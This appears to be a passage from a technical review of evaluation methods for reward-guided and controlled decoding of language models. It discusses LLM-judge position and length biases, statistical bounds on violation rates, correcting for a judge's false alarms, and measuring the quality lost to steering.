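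*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no option to declare a tie. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the least affected judge, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected, compared with about 50% for a judge choosing at random.

Newer or larger models are often better judges, but not reliably. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges. The first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 points with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 19.2 points with Qwen 3 8B, the worst of the judges. More than half the judges moved at least four places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on one task may not do well on the next.

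The direction of the bias also varies. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model picked whichever summary came second in 273 pairs and whichever came first in only 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 and one. Developers therefore have to measure a judge's bias with their own prompts and their own kind of text, rather than subtract a published figure.

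The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. This complicates evaluating controlled decoding, because light steering produces responses much like the base model's.

The usual remedy for a judge's bias towards the first or second response is to run every comparison in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times. Wang and colleagues randomised the order instead, which requires half as many judgements. Suppose that in 100 pairs the judge prefers the steered response in both orders 45 times and the base model's response in both orders 25 times, and its choice changes with the order in the other 30. A single random order would give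 the steered model about 60 wins and 40 losses. That total is fair on average, but it counts about half of the 30 undecided pairs as wins. Using both orders gives 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties, and the ties show how often the judge's choice depended on the order.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that even when judges rate one response at a time, the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores biases their ratings. To counter this bias, the paper proposes varying that order systematically and combining the results.

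### Length and familiar wording

Judges can also favour long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found this bias to be strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones. The bias can inflate controlled decoding's scores because steering for helpfulness tends to lengthen replies, as it did in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments.

The paper also explains why more comparisons won't help. If steered responses are longer and the judge keeps choosing them, either the longer responses are better or the judge favors length, and both explanations fit the data equally well however many verdicts the developer collects. The developer can separate them with a few labels from a trusted source or a new comparison set that controls for length.

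The effect of familiarity on a judge is harder to control. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour text they wrote themselves, and perhaps any text they find predictable. Steering makes a model choose words it would otherwise have avoided, so a judge from the same family as the base model might mark steered responses down for being unusual, even when they meet the objective better. Using a judge from another family reduces this risk.

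### Two evaluators, two verdicts

In the tests of LARA, changing the multiplier (μ) greatly altered the separate reward and cost models' ratings of best-of-N but hardly altered GPT-4o-mini's. To find out why, Chittepu and colleagues calculated the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across all methods and multipliers. The correlation was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the reward and cost models, where 1 would mean that the two ratings always rise and fall together and 0 that they have no linear relationship. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini combines both qualities into a general impression of how good a response is. LARA gives up some of one quality to gain more of the other, so a rating that combines them would hardly change. The researchers recommend the reward and cost models for checking the trade-off and GPT-4o-mini as an extra measure of overall quality.

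Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's scores may have been accurate and the dedicated models' scores wrong, because helpfulness and harmlessness may have been correlated in these responses. A confused reply, for instance, is poor on both counts, but a cost model trained to recognise dangerous content may give it a good score for containing none. This clearly happened in InferenceGuard's tests, where a cost model passed text that was barely grammatical. The evaluation models also came from the group that released BeaverTails, the dataset on which Chittepu and colleagues trained the models used for steering, so the two sets of models may share some mistakes.

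The low correlation doesn't settle which evaluator is more accurate, because two models that returned random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. If people rated a few hundred of the disputed responses for each quality separately, their ratings might correlate at 0.7, at 0.1 or somewhere between, and the result would show which evaluator was closer. Until then, Chittepu and colleagues' recommendation is reasonable for the narrow purpose of checking that μ changes what it should. Findings that both evaluators support, such as Safe RLHF having the best overall balance, deserve more confidence.

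Studies disagree partly because they define helpfulness differently. Einbinder and colleagues told their judge to ignore its own safety guidelines and count a response as helpful only if it did what the user asked, so a safe alternative to a criminal request is unhelpful. SITAlign presents such an alternative as a success, the response that suggested a funeral director when asked about dismembering a body. Both definitions are defensible, but helpfulness scores from the two studies can't be compared.

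### One model as labeller and judge

Einbinder and colleagues' study of value-filtered decoding used Llama 3.1 8B to label the responses on which they trained the safety scorer, to judge whether the final responses were safe and helpful, and as one of the base models. For HH-RLHF alone, the training set had 5,000 prompts with 24 responses each, or 120,000 labels.

One mistake can pass through every stage. Suppose Llama wrongly labels lock-picking instructions as safe whenever they begin with a warning. The scorer then learns to give such text a high value, the filter lets it through, and the final evaluation records a safe response. Measured safety could even rise as the decoder gets better at producing this kind of text.

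The researchers compared the judge's labels with their own and agreed on 256 of 280 responses (91.4%), after revising the judge's instructions several times to improve agreement. If any of the 280 guided those revisions, the figure is somewhat too high. The 8.6% error rate is also close to the size of the effect under study. On HH-RLHF, the middle of the filter's five settings raised the share of harmless responses by 9.5 percentage points. The judge's mistakes needn't cancel that gain, since many would affect filtered and unfiltered responses alike. But we can't tell from the agreement rate how many of the 24 disagreements were dangerous responses that the judge passed.

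The shared judge is less of a problem for comparing decoding methods than for measuring the absolute level of safety, because all the methods used the same scorer and could benefit from the same mistakes. Einbinder and colleagues also used a reward model from another source and measured similarity to the base model. Neither measure depends on Llama's safety judgments, which supports their claim that the filter preserves the base model's responses, but these measures do little to support the safety figures.

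### Steering with one model and scoring with another

A direct remedy is to steer with one reward model and evaluate with another. Wang and colleagues did this for their smoothed threshold, which replaces the ordinary reward with one that rises steeply around a prompt-specific cutoff.

| Decoder | Model used for steering | Model used for scoring | Ordinary reward | Smoothed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
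| ARGS, Llama3-8B-Instruct | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Controlled Decoding, Qwen3-8B | UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| ARGS, Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The smoothed threshold did better each time, so its advantage isn't limited to the model used for steering. The gain was smallest with Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM-13B, which often rank the same two responses differently. The comparison leaves out unsteered responses, which would be easy to add, so it can't show whether either kind of steering improved on the base model according to the second evaluator.

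Two models with different names may still share a developer, training data or a base model, which makes them likely to share errors. The safest choice is a model that differs in all three. When a full second evaluation would cost too much, it is still useful to have a second judge check a small sample. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* used GPT-5.1 as its main judge and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge on 50 of the same questions. The two agreed moderately well on which answers were faithful to their sources but differed in how high they scored them, which is another reason not to use one judge's threshold for another.

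### Why a win-tie rate doesn't establish that a requirement was met

Many of the studies so far report a win-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which a response is judged as good as or better than a rival's. Wang and colleagues' smoothed threshold averaged 66.8% against the ordinary reward over six tests, each with 300 prompts.

Sampling error is the easy part. For a single comparison with a rate of 66.8% on 300 prompts, the standard error is

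√( 0.668 × 0.332 / 300 ) = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 61% to 72%.

That interval is well above 50%, but because ties count as wins, it doesn't show that the method won more often than it lost. If a third of the 300 comparisons were ties, the method won 33.5% and lost 33.2%, which is nearly even. If there were no ties, it won about twice as often as it lost. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10, so ties may have been common. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would remove the ambiguity.

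Comparing a decoder with a rival shows which one scores higher, but not whether either meets the objective. Suppose that acceptable responses score at least 0.9 for safety, and that a decoder raises the scores of three responses from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. It wins every comparison, but none of its responses is acceptable. Another decoder could narrowly lose most comparisons with an excellent rival while meeting the requirement every time. The 50% win-tie rate that *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* set for secondary objectives has this weakness.

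Win-tie rates also combine several qualities. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, so a more detailed response might win despite being less safe. Such a rate is useful for detecting reward hacking, but checking a requirement like "99% of responses are safe" means counting the unsafe ones.

### How much a clean test proves

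Suppose a developer tests 300 responses and finds no violations. The true rate is probably not zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing 300 clean responses in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

which is just under 5%. Rates above 1% make the result even less likely, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of responses. It gives 1% for 300, and about 3,000 clean responses would be needed to support a limit of 0.1%.

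A test of 300 responses with no violations is therefore just large enough to support the requirement that 99% of responses be safe. With one violation, the developer would need 473 responses to support the same limit. The developer should decide on that number before starting, because adding responses until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

The calculation also assumes 300 separately sampled prompts. If the developer had used only 30 prompts and sampled ten responses to each, the test could have missed a whole category of question. Even if nearly one prompt in ten produced a violation every time, a sample of 30 would have a 5% chance of containing none of them. Testing a random sample of ordinary prompts also gives no upper limit on how often people can get harmful answers when they search for prompts that fail.

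The 1% limit covers only violations that the evaluator can detect. If the evaluator catches 90% of all violations, the limit rises to about 1.1%. Testing more responses will not reveal a type of violation that the evaluator always misses.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Judges also flag good responses, and when violations are rare these false alarms can outnumber the real ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Write θ for the true share of violations, d for the share of violations the judge catches, and e for the share of good responses it wrongly flags. The share of all responses that it flags is then

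f = d · θ + e · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (f − e) / (d − e)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations, wrongly flags 5% of good responses, and flags 8% of everything it sees. The true rate is

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.035

or about 3.5%. In 1,000 responses, there would be about 35 violations, of which the judge catches 32. It also flags 48 of the 965 good responses, which brings the total to 80. Six in ten of its flags are wrong, and a decoder with no violations at all would still appear to have a rate of 5%.

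*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and estimates d and e from responses that people have labelled. Both estimates have errors, but here errors in e, the false-alarm rate, matter far more. If e were 7%, the answer would drop from 3.5% to 1.2%, and if it were 3%, the answer would rise to 5.7%. Changing d by two points moves the answer by only about 0.1 points. A developer should therefore spend most of the labelling effort on good responses, which are used to estimate e. With 100 good responses, an estimate of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too large to be useful here, but with 1,000 the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

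*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when d − e is small. If a judge catches 60% of violations and flags 40% of good responses, a one-point error in f would shift the estimate by five points, so the correction isn't worth making.

The same paper points out that developers can reuse d and e for a new base model only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on its text. That condition may not hold under steering, because a decoder removes the violations that its scorer detects. If the judge detects the same ones, the violations that remain will mostly be ones that both miss. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations in the base model's responses but only 50% in the steered ones. The observed 8% would then mean a true rate of 6.7%, almost twice the corrected figure. The labelled responses should therefore come from the steered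 model.

A different method, PPI++, estimates the violation rate from people's labels and uses the judge to adjust that estimate. Suppose people find violations in 4% of 500 steered responses. The judge flags 9% of those 500, and 8% of a much larger set from the same decoder. The 500 seem to contain slightly more violations than usual, so the simplest version of the method lowers the estimate by one percentage point, to 3%. The full version applies only part of that adjustment if the judge's verdicts only weakly predict people's.

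When the judge flags few responses, people can also read them all. In the example, reviewing the 80 flagged responses would take an hour or two and confirm about 32 violations. Dividing that number by the 90% catch rate again gives 35 in 1,000, without using the false-alarm rate. This review doesn't find violations that the judge missed, so the reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged responses.

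### Measuring what control cost

A decoder can meet every requirement by refusing every request, so an evaluation must also compare the decoder's responses with the base model's on the same prompts.

A loss of fluency is the easiest to overlook, because the reward may not reflect it. Wang and colleagues measured how often responses repeated the same sequences of words. On the Reddit questions in SHP, one of the simpler reward adjustments they tried with Controlled Decoding raised the average reward from 2.95 to 3.09 but lowered the diversity score from 0.79 to 0.69, meaning that the text had become noticeably more repetitive.

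Einbinder and colleagues measured similarity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists for the steered and unsteered versions. This detects a change of subject well, but it may be much less sensitive to the difference between explaining how to make a weapon and explaining why one shouldn't, since both texts are about the weapon. They also counted the responses identical to the base model's, which is a cruder measure but leaves no room for interpretation. Most steering methods change every response, so for them a useful reference point is how much two unsteered responses to the same prompt differ, since some of the apparent effect of steering may be ordinary sampling variation.

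An average can hide responses that the decoder made worse. If the share of acceptable responses rises from 84% to 91%, the decoder may have fixed seven bad responses in every hundred and harmed none, or fixed ten and spoiled three that were acceptable. To tell which happened, the developer has to group the prompts by whether the base model's response was acceptable and evaluate each group separately. Any loss of quality in the acceptable group has no offsetting benefit, because those responses did not need fixing.
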